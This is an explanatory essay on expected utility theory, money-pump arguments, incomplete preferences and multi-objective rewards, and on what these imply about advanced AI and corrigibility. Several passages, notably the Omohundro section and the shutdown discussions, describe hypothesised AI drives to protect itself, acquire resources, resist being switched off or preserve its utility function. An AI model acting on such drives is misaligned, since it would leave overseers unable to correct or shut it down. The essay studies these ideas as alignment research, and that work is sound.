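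Now suppose that Palermo gets 0.3 by the same method, and that someone offers her an even chance of Naples or Palermo. Independence allows us to replace each city with the lottery she finds equally good, without making the offer better or worse for her. Her overall chance of Rome is then:

(1/2 × 0.6) + (1/2 × 0.3) = 0.45

This is also the expected utility of the offer. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of Rome that she would find equally good, and she prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. So she would choose a city with a utility of 0.5 over the offer, and the offer over a city with a utility of 0.4.

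### Money pumps

The theorem doesn't give an agent a reason to satisfy its axioms. Philosophers and economists have tried to provide a reason through money-pump arguments. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to swap what she has for something she prefers. She starts with A and $10.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
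| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

She wanted to make every trade, but she now has what she started with and $3 less. If the offers continue, she will have A and $1 after nine trades. No utility function represents her preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

The transitivity axiom also rules out some preferences that don't form a full cycle. An agent might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefer A to C. She could swap A for B and then B for C for free, and then pay a dollar to get A back. But her preferences don't require her to accept the free swaps.

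To defend independence, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, adapts a well-known problem about gambles called the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, these two preferences require:

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m)

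0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m)

Doubling both sides of the lower line gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the upper line. The preferences violate independence because the 45 and 50 per cent gambles are the other two options with a coin toss added, where heads pays nothing.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump by adding a switch, which starts at A. If the coin lands tails, the player gets $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the toss, he prefers the 45 per cent chance of $5 million to the 50 per cent chance of $1 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, he prefers the certain million, so he pays another penny to move the switch back, and has spent two pennies to end up where he started.

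Someone might reply that they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that a person can value this feeling and that expected utility theory doesn't account for it. But the feeling lasts only for the minute before the game, and he doubts that it is worth more than what another $4 million could do.

A more serious problem is that a player who foresaw his second payment could decide not to make the first. The agent with cyclic preferences could also refuse her first trade if she knew where it would lead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson addresses this problem in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends each of the four axioms as a requirement of rationality. He needs pumps that work even on agents who know in advance what trades they will face. Critics have mainly attacked his argument for completeness, an axiom that his arguments for the other three assume.

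Continuity is the hardest axiom to defend in this way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would keep B rather than take a gamble on A that carried any risk of C, however small. Suppose also that she would still prefer A to B if A cost her a penny. Then she must prefer A minus a penny to a lottery that gives her C one time in a billion and A otherwise. So she will pay a penny to remove that risk, and just as much to remove a risk a million times smaller. This is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because she gets rid of a risk. If C is bad enough, she might think the penny well spent.

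### From money pumps to predictions about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this reasoning to predict how AI systems would behave. In a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he accepted that an AI that had developed in some complicated way need not obey a list of axioms. He thought it a stronger argument that disobeying them harms the agent, so he replaced the axioms with what he called vulnerabilities, which use up an agent's resources without benefiting it. One of his examples is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The driver will go round in circles, wasting time and energy even if nobody tries to exploit him.

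Omohundro also described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals encounter, and this bird's ancestors had not encountered car bumpers. But an AI that can change its own design could look for weaknesses in advance and remove them. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems of every design would come to maximize expected utility, and that economic theory would describe them much better than it describes people.

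Omohundro predicted that such a system, with almost any goal, would try to use its resources efficiently and acquire more, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy. It would also look for new ways to reach its goal and try to avoid destruction. A chess program might resist being switched off, even if its programmer had never imagined that it could, because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but allowed that an explicit goal could override them. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he adds that almost all systems will protect their utility functions from modification, though he discusses some exceptions.

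Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, explains in more detail how avoiding waste leads to a common scale. He imagines a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and leaves out several such machines, he could save more lives by moving the money to the machines. Once he can no longer save more lives by moving money, he will have bought the options that cost less than some price per life, say $500,000, and rejected those that cost more. (Very large projects are an exception, because he may be unable to afford them however little they cost per life.) Robert need not have this price in mind, and he does not care about money for its own sake.

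Robert has only one aim, but Yudkowsky extends the argument to agents who want several kinds of thing. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. We can tell she did badly without knowing how much she likes oranges compared with apples. She would have avoided this kind of loss if she had traded as though an orange were always worth the same number of apples.

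We can set out the argument about AI as follows:

1. If an agent does not act as if it maximizes the expected value of one utility function, some series of choices would cost it something it values and bring it nothing in return.
2. If developers, competitors or an AI itself put enough effort into making the AI effective, they will remove such losses.
3. So an advanced AI will act as if it maximizes the expected value of one utility function.
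4. An agent that maximizes expected utility pursues goals in the world, and almost any goal gives it reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
5. So an advanced AI will pursue goals in the world, protect itself and acquire resources.

### What ought to be coherent and what will be

These steps involve three separate claims: that rational agents ought to be coherent, that advanced AI will be coherent, and that a coherent AI will pursue goals in the world. Gustafsson's book supports only the first. If he is right, people who make the usual choices in the Allais paradox are irrational, but they make those choices anyway. So the fact that an AI ought to be coherent isn't enough to predict that it will be.

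*AI prediction case study 5*, an early critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to maximize expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists what would be needed for the prospect of losses to make an agent change its preferences without outside intervention. The agent would have to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it depends on how all its preferences fit together. The likely losses would have to be large enough to be worth its attention, and it would have to be able to change its own preferences. It would also have to treat the loss as a reason to change. An agent with cyclic preferences might instead reason that, since each trade was an improvement, losing $3 must have been an improvement too.

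Yudkowsky's prediction is more cautious than premise 3. He says that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, because there are too many possibilities to consider, but he thinks people would be unable to spot the mistakes that remained in a powerful AI. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes the same point. Strong and general optimization should already have removed any violation of coherence that is simple enough for humans to predict. This gives us a reason to treat such an AI *as if* it were coherent, but it holds only if the optimization is general. A system trained hard on a narrow range of tasks might still make obvious mistakes elsewhere.

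### The objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Even if advanced AI will be coherent, it may not pursue goals in the world. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that we can describe anything an agent does as maximizing expected utility. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be an action. We then define:

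U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and in three successive seconds it twitches left, left and right. If a utility function gives 1 point for each twitch that matches this sequence, the robot scores 3, and any other sequence would have scored less. The robot therefore maximizes that function. A utility function can be built the same way for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A, or for one that follows a long list of randomly chosen actions. None of these agents seems to have a goal, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit them.

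The theorem allows this because the axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but not what they are about. If an outcome can be a whole history of the world, a money pump need not show that the agent has made a mistake. Suppose Fifi pays to fly to Rome and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but she has not been foolish if she wanted a weekend in Rome. The agent who traded A for C, C for B, and B for A might similarly have wanted to make those trades.

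We could rule this out by requiring outcomes to be snapshots of the world at a single time. The agent would then have A and $10 in one snapshot and A and $7 in a later one, so she would be worse off if she wants money. But Shah points out that an AI's utility function need not be defined over snapshots, and that one defined this way leaves out things we care about. For example, whether Fifi has kept her promise depends on what she said last week as well as on where she is now.

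Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, because it could predict the future accurately and know how to change it without using this knowledge when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but he thinks this supports his point, because we would then be relying on facts about what people build and not only on the system's intelligence. He also notes that Omohundro defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Omohundro therefore assumes that AI systems have goals, and concludes only that they will pursue them consistently.

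Shah accepts that an AI would probably be goal-directed if it stored an explicit utility function and used it to choose. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, whereas the twitching robot's function may be as long as a list of everything the robot will ever do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that every object maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever the object causes and 0 to everything else. But it argues that if it is a *good idea* to model something as maximizing expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. The robot's function is a poor model because we can't write it down until we already know how the robot will twitch. By contrast, if we know that a chess program's goal is to win, we can often predict its moves in positions it has never faced.

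### A pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a coherent agent could in principle behave in any way, but argues that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. An agent that looks coherent from the outside may also have conflicting preferences, and the conflict may eventually change what it does.

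She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other couple cannot agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner will let the other drive off. Both cars are parked for now, but we would expect the second couple to settle their disagreement and leave. Similarly, a twitching robot could have preferences that its twitches do not serve. If it could notice this and change itself, it would probably stop twitching.

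Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. The program agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. The user now pays $6 a week instead of $5, for less access than at the start. We could invent a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases highest. But if the program's actual goals are for its user to have money and a good membership, and it weighs these differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its developers and users also have a reason to change it, and a competing program without this fault might replace it.

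Grace argues that becoming more consistent would probably make an agent more goal-directed, because it would keep most of what it already wanted. She imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. Once consistent, it is much more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to want an elaborate sequence of trades or something unrelated, such as riding a dolphin. A consistent agent would also waste less effort. A company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and would get further with any one of them.

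Shah's argument and Grace's reply are compatible. He shows that premise 4 is false as stated, because an agent can maximize expected utility without pursuing anything we would recognize as a goal. She gives a reason to expect that an agent with conflicting goals will come to pursue them more consistently. But her reason applies only to agents that already have something like goals, and AI Impacts limits its conclusion to systems with some minimal goal-directedness. To predict that an AI will pursue goals in the world, we therefore need evidence about what its training has led it to want, which coherence can't provide. Grace expects that AI systems with anything like preferences will start out wanting ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

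Grace also argues that preferences can vary with circumstances and still be coherent. A creature that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days is coherent if it cares what day it is. It would have no reason of its own to change, although its owner might have a reason to change it if he never wanted to give more than thirteen. Grace does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans notice conflicts among their preferences and try to resolve them, but after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, they still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She adds that humans may be a poor guide to AI, because well-designed computers have quickly done other things that took humans just as long.

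## The objection that rational preferences can be incomplete

Completeness, the first of the theorem's four axioms, requires Fifi to prefer a weekend in Rome, prefer a weekend with her friend, or be exactly indifferent between them. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought all the axioms describe people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. Decision theorists who try to do without it still quote him, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) does. If a capable AI could have incomplete preferences, it would not have to act as if it maximized one utility function.

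### The missing theorem

Writers on AI often cite theorems in support of the coherence argument. The argument needs a theorem stating that any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than some other strategy in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, checked the cited theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that none of them states this.

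Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses, and neither does a similar theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities from her preferences. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into bets that are sure to lose money, but they restrict her beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as a professional version of his own demonstrations, comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

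Thornley also objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness when he tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of vulnerabilities. An agent without circular preferences may still leave many pairs of options unranked. The remaining arguments for expected utility are money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they rest on assumptions that someone could reject. Gustafsson's book gives the fullest set of these, all of which depend on his argument for completeness.

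Several readers thought Thornley was quarrelling over a word. One commented that he might as well announce that there are no voting impossibility theorems, because Arrow's theorem also has assumptions that might not hold. Thornley answered that people could use "coherence theorem" for whatever they liked, but still no theorem would support the premise about dominated strategies. He was arguing that some agents that don't maximize expected utility have no weakness of this kind at all, which goes further than the familiar point that an agent's weaknesses may never come to light. His title is provocative, but his case depends on whether he is right about those agents.

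### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent who has to choose between two things can still have incomplete preferences, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Suppose someone can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, and does not mind which. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will prefer that one, so she was indifferent. Now suppose she can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and again has no preference. She might still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. If so, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. Unlike an indifferent agent, she considers neither at least as desirable as the other.

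No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give the album the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, while giving the egg with a dollar a higher number than the egg alone.

Gaps in preference can also show up in behaviour. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes choosing ice cream on three days. On Monday he picks unpredictably between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the mint comes with chocolate chips, and he still picks unpredictably. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he reliably picks mint with chips over plain mint. An observer could infer from these choices that he has a gap, without knowing anything about his thoughts.

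One commenter doubted that an advanced AI would have gaps, because it could work out whether it valued the egg or the album more. More thought would remove gaps that come from ignorance, but it helps only if one option does matter more to the agent. Fifi may know that her friend has only a cold, and know exactly what Rome would be like, and still find that a free hotel breakfast would not settle her choice.

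### A money pump for completeness

Gustafsson discusses a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar taken away A−. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. She starts with the egg, and she knows that she will get two offers:

1. She can swap the egg for the album. She does not prefer the egg, so she may accept.
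2. She can then swap the album for the egg if she pays a dollar. She does not prefer the album to A−, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. But her preferences don't require her to accept either offer, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences wanted to make every trade.

To strengthen the argument, Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. At the second offer she can no longer get A, so taking A− is as rational as keeping B. But making both swaps is irrational, and he holds that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational. He concludes that she is rational only if she keeps A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. He then uses this requirement to build a pump in which she must take every step,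 given her preferences.

Thornley thinks an agent can defeat both pumps with a simple policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has swapped the egg (A) for the album, she refuses A−, because she likes it less than A, and keeps the album.

He also shows that the policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what offers she will get, and she can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would force her to act against a preference if it ruled out B as worse than A, but C was worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would then have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse, and she would have kept A.

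A deployed AI will rarely know every offer in advance, but surprises can also cause losses for an agent with complete preferences. Such an agent might give up A because it expects to get something better, and then find that it can choose only between two options worse than A. Thornley attributes these losses to the agent's mistaken beliefs.

Another commenter found a fault in the original policy. Suppose Fifi turns down $50 for her valuable lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and someone then offers her $40 for it. The policy forbids her to take the $40 because she already turned down $50. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about how uncertain events turned out.

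### Choices that depend on the past

The policy makes the agent's choices depend on her history. Two people who both hold the album may be offered an egg in exchange for the album and a dollar, and only the one who gave up an egg earlier has to refuse. Gustafsson thinks such differences are irrational because the two now face the same options.

Thornley answers that the argument about AI needs a different premise, that an advanced AI's choices *will not* depend on options it has lost. He sees little reason to believe this, since an AI would benefit from following his policy. In 2025 he added that an agent can certainly make a plan and stick to it, whether or not philosophers consider this rational. This is a good reply to a prediction about AI, but it doesn't show that Gustafsson is wrong about rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and concludes that rational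 agents need not be representable as expected-utility maximizers. But someone who accepts Gustafsson's premise could agree that Thornley's agent loses nothing and still call it irrational.

The policy might also seem to defend cyclic preferences, since, as one commenter pointed out, even an agent who has them can avoid any money pump by refusing whatever trade would complete it. But that agent has to refuse something she strictly prefers. The owner of the album gives up nothing she prefers when she keeps it, so she sacrifices less by following the policy.

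Other readers replied that an agent with gaps in its preferences and a good memory will look as if its preferences were complete. Thornley partly agrees. If the agent has chosen A over B, it must from then on act as if it prefers A to a worsened B, but it can still have a gap between A and an improved B. He accepts that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

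### Agents made of several subagents

Decision theorists often represent an agent with gaps in its preferences by several utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers X to Y only if X has the higher expected utility on every function. We can think of each function as belonging to a subagent with a veto. One of Fifi's subagents might care mostly about rest and the other mostly about friendship. Both want a better hotel if she goes to Rome, but they disagree about whether she should go.

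The AI researcher John Wentworth, who proposed this model in an earlier post, had such agents trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. This rule prevents the pump with the egg and the album, because the agent never gives up the egg. But Thornley points out that the rule can also make an agent miss a gain. If the agent could swap A for B and then B for an improved A, it would refuse the first swap and so never get to make the second.

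The model also has the surprising consequence that Fifi can prefer a gamble to an option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to that option. Suppose Rome has a utility of 4 for the subagent for rest and 0 for the subagent for friendship, while a weekend with the friend has a utility of 0 for the first and 4 for the second. A day at a local spa with a short visit to the friend has a utility of 1 for both. A coin toss between Rome and the weekend with the friend has an expected utility of 2 for both, so Fifi prefers the coin toss to the spa day, even though she prefers neither Rome nor the weekend with the friend to it.

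This violates a principle called Negative Dominance, which requires anyone who prefers one lottery to another to prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom if an agent's preferences have gaps across a rich enough range of options. Anyone who defends such gaps must therefore give up one of these two plausible principles. People with complete preferences don't face this choice, because one lottery can have a higher average than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

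### Commitments that close gaps

Wentworth and David Lorell argued that subagents would gain by making deals with each other, and that these deals would close the gaps in the agent's preferences. We can illustrate this with odds from a comment on Wentworth's *What's hard about the shutdown problem*. Suppose a raffle offers Fifi a 10 per cent chance of Rome with a good hotel, a 40 per cent chance of Rome with a bad hotel, and a 50 per cent chance of a weekend with her friend. If she wins the bad hotel, she has a 75 per cent chance of being able to swap it for the weekend. If she wins the weekend, she has a 60 per cent chance of being able to swap it for the good hotel. She can make at most one swap, and she decides before the draw which swaps she would accept.

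| Swaps she would accept | Good hotel | Bad hotel | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Bad hotel for friend | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Friend for good hotel | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 10% | 50% |

There is a gap between the options in each swap, so Fifi has no reason to make either swap by itself. But making both is better than making neither, because she has the same chance of seeing her friend and a better chance of a good hotel. Both subagents would agree to this. If she commits to making both swaps, she will act as if she prefers the good hotel to seeing her friend, and seeing her friend to the bad hotel.

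The gain gives her a reason to reject the first row, but not to choose the last one. Picking one of the middle rows overrides neither subagent's veto. Each middle row also fits a complete ranking that puts her friend either above both hotels or below both. So Fifi has to act as if her preferences were complete, although they don't determine which complete ranking she acts on. Wentworth thinks a single agent with gaps in its preferences would bind itself just as subagents would by trading, but he says he has not worked out the mathematics.

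Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, answers Wentworth and Lorell's claim that gaps lead agents to play dominated strategies. He proposes that an agent compare whole plans, including what it would do after each possible outcome of chance events. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan or was worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. In the raffle, the rule would exclude only the first row.

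Petersen also asks whether repeated choices would gradually remove the gaps in the agent's preferences, a process he calls "trammelling". He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in another direction. Once it walks toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. He concludes that carrying out a plan does not give an agent a preference. This part of his case is a conceptual argument, but he also proves some limits on trammelling for agents that discover options they had not imagined. If such an agent can compare options within groups but not between them, its choice among the best options in the different groups stays open. These proofs leave out chance events.

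Wentworth replies that the agent's behavior is what matters. If it picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, he thinks the trammelling has happened all at once. Petersen answers that a complete ranking would still predict the agent's choices badly. Suppose the agent picks B when it could have had A. If we infer that it is indifferent between them, we will expect it to choose an improved B over A next time, but it might choose A.

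Petersen is right that gaps still affect which plan the agent adopts. But an agent with gaps might act like a maximizer of one utility function on one occasion and of another the next time it faces the same options, so we can't infer that it has one utility function throughout. Wentworth's point still matters to anyone relying on a gap to control an AI, for example by giving it no preference about when people shut it down. Such an AI might still make deals across the gap that affect when it shuts down. Thornley answers that interfering with shutdown would use up resources, so one side of the deal would always get slightly worse. A commenter doubted that this would be enough, because most people with a gap between two things would accept a dollar less of one for a billion dollars more of the other. The AI's gap would have to persist however large the improvement on the other side.

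Even if an AI can keep the gaps in its preferences without losing anything, it might not keep them. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) points out that an agent has a reason to protect its preferences from change, because it is more likely to get what it wants if it keeps wanting it. It has no similar reason to protect a gap. Training may also matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people whose judgments developers use to train AI generally have to say which of two answers they prefer, and can't say the two are incomparable. Someone who chooses arbitrarily between incomparable answers then leaves the same record as someone with a slight preference, so an AI could learn a complete ranking from people who don't have one.

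## AI designs that keep several objectives separate

Developers could also build an AI without a single utility function by giving it several objectives and never combining them into one number. They usually combine the objectives, however. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. Researchers disagree about whether one such number can express everything people want a system to do.

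### The reward dispute

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated what researchers now call the reward hypothesis, that having a goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single reward. Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues argued that reward is sufficient in *Reward is enough* (2021). Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), where "scalar" means consisting of one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) summarizes the objection, which is that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

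In 2022 and 2023, two other groups studied which preferences a single reward can represent. They extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms from single choices to sequences of events, and derived rewards from the extended axioms. A single reward is enough for an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms, but people can still dispute whether the preferences we want an AI to have would satisfy them.

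Maximizing a single number remains the standard in practice. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys the stage of training that fits a language model to human preferences. It treats the number of objectives as a design choice, but defines the basic task as maximizing one expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) accept that training on human preferences has made models more helpful and safer on average, but argue that a single score hides what happens when values conflict. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement between groups of people or missing information, and gave them to four models. By their criteria, only 13.7 per cent of the responses handled the difficulty well. They didn't compare different ways of building a reward, so the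 result doesn't show that single rewards caused the failures.

### Weighted sums

A *vector* reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. An option is dominated if another scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Removing dominated options often leaves more than one. The most common way to choose among those left is scalarization, which combines each option's numbers into a single number, usually by a weighted sum.

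Bao and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks a model for code to analyse a vulnerability. Suppose the model could respond in three ways, with these invented scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full working code | 10 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 |
| General guidance | 4 | 4 |

No response is better than another on both objectives. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the full code scores 10w, the refusal scores 10 − 10w, and the guidance always scores 4. The guidance beats the full code only if w is below 0.4, and beats the refusal only if w is above 0.6. A model that maximizes a weighted sum will therefore refuse or provide the full code, whatever the weights. On a graph of the two scores, the straight line between the refusal and the full code passes through (5, 5). The guidance lies below this line, and a weighted sum can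 never select a point below such a line.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against using one number. If we multiply the two scores instead of adding them, the guidance gets 16 and the others get 0. The product is a valid utility function, and an agent could maximize its expected value. Such an agent would prefer the guidance to a coin toss between the full code and the refusal, even though the toss has a higher average score on both objectives. It values having some helpfulness and some safety in the same response, which the two averages don't measure.

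Bao and colleagues also object that, in a weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for a severe safety violation. Multiplying the scores solves this only if the violation brings the safety score to exactly zero. A designer who wants no amount of helpfulness to make up for a loss of safety needs a different rule.

### Lexicographic ordering

A lexicographic ordering ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. If safety comes before helpfulness, a response that scores 5.01 for safety and 0 for helpfulness ranks above one that scores 5 for safety and a million for helpfulness. The refusal would rank first under this ordering because its safety score of 10 is the highest, so the general guidance would again not be chosen.

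If an agent compares lotteries by their average score on each objective in turn, its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity. If safety comes first, the agent will never give up a dull, safe answer for a chance of a useful one when there is any risk of an unsafe one. Any such risk lowers the average safety score, and the agent compares usefulness only when safety scores are tied.

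In general, no single real-valued function can represent such an ordering. Suppose that safety can take any value from 0 to 1, and that each level of safety has one useless answer and one useful answer. The function would have to give the useful answer a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because every answer at a safer level must get a higher number than every answer at a less safe one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as points between 0 and 1. This is impossible because there are more points than fractions. If an agent has only a finite list of options, though, we can number them in order.

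The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom except continuity still maximizes expected utility in a sense. Its utilities are vectors instead of single numbers, and it compares their averages lexicographically. Hausner's theorem does not specify how many numbers each vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a simple case in which two are enough. They assume that one outcome is so bad that *any* chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, and that the agent's preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity. They then show that we can write the utilities as:

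u(safe outcome) = (0, its ordinary utility)

u(unsafe outcome) = (−1, 0)

The agent chooses the lottery with the best chance of staying safe. If two lotteries are equally safe, it chooses the one with the higher expected utility.

In their example, an agent makes four moves on a small map, where leaving certain squares carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. From one starting square, the agent turns away from a large reward because the other direction is safer. From another, it goes for the reward because both directions are equally risky.

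To extend the theory to sequences of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call memorylessness. Apart from events that end the sequence, past events must not change the agent's preferences about the future. When only one kind of outcome is unsafe, this gives a rule for the utility of an event *e* followed by a future τ:

u(e, then τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ))

Here u₁(τ) and u₂(τ) are the two utilities of the future, r(e) is the reward for the event, and γ(e) sets how much the later reward counts. The quantity 1 + u₁(τ) is the chance that the future is safe. If there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster later, a reward of 10 now counts as 9, because rewards that the agent collects before a disaster count as zero.

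Memorylessness is a substantial assumption. Suppose Fifi prefers going to Rome to visiting her friend, but prefers visiting him if she has already promised to. Her preferences violate memorylessness. They would satisfy it only if we described going to Rome after the promise as "going to Rome and breaking a promise", which includes the past in the event.

Such an agent loses little else by giving up continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones and the numbers of states and actions are finite, the agent has a fixed plan that is best from every starting point and never requires random choices. Ordinary single-reward agents have such a plan too. But if an agent maximizes one objective subject to a limit on another, its best plan can depend on where it starts and can require random choices, because such limits violate independence as well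 as continuity.

The three approaches also lead to different routes when the shortest way to a target crosses a dangerous area. An agent with a penalty for danger will cut through the area if this saves enough distance. An agent with a limit on danger will cut through as far as the limit allows, and a lexicographic agent will go around. Shakerinava and colleagues add that a lexicographic ordering is appropriate only when people would not trade one objective for the other, which may be uncommon.

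### Five values for an AI that accepts correction

A possible case is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, which researchers call *corrigibility*. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an AI with five separate utility functions, or "heads", in order of priority:

1. Deference: it waits for a human's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: it keeps the off switch working.
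3. Truthfulness: it makes only true statements.
4. Low impact: it avoids changing what anyone could achieve later, as measured by a set of other goals.
5. Task reward: it does its job well.

Nayebi studies these heads in a game. The AI and a human each see part of the situation. The AI can send a message and then act at once, wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The deference head gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either of the other moves. The AI maximizes the weighted sum of all five heads:

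U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights must decrease down the list and satisfy three further conditions. The condition on deference is α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where B is the largest possible size of the task reward. The weight on switch access does not appear in this condition because waiting never disables the switch.

Suppose B is 1 and the low-impact head's smallest penalty is half a point. Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then satisfy all the conditions. If the AI waits but everything else goes as badly as possible, it scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. If it acts without approval and everything else goes as well as possible, it scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. So waiting always scores higher. By similar arguments, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in this game waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and does its task as well as it can within those limits.

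A corrigible AI can still do harm. Suppose acting has a value of −2, switching off has a value of −1, and the human approves everything. The AI will wait for approval and then act, even though switching off would do less harm. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the AI off whenever acting looks worse than stopping, and that switching it off is not harmful on average.

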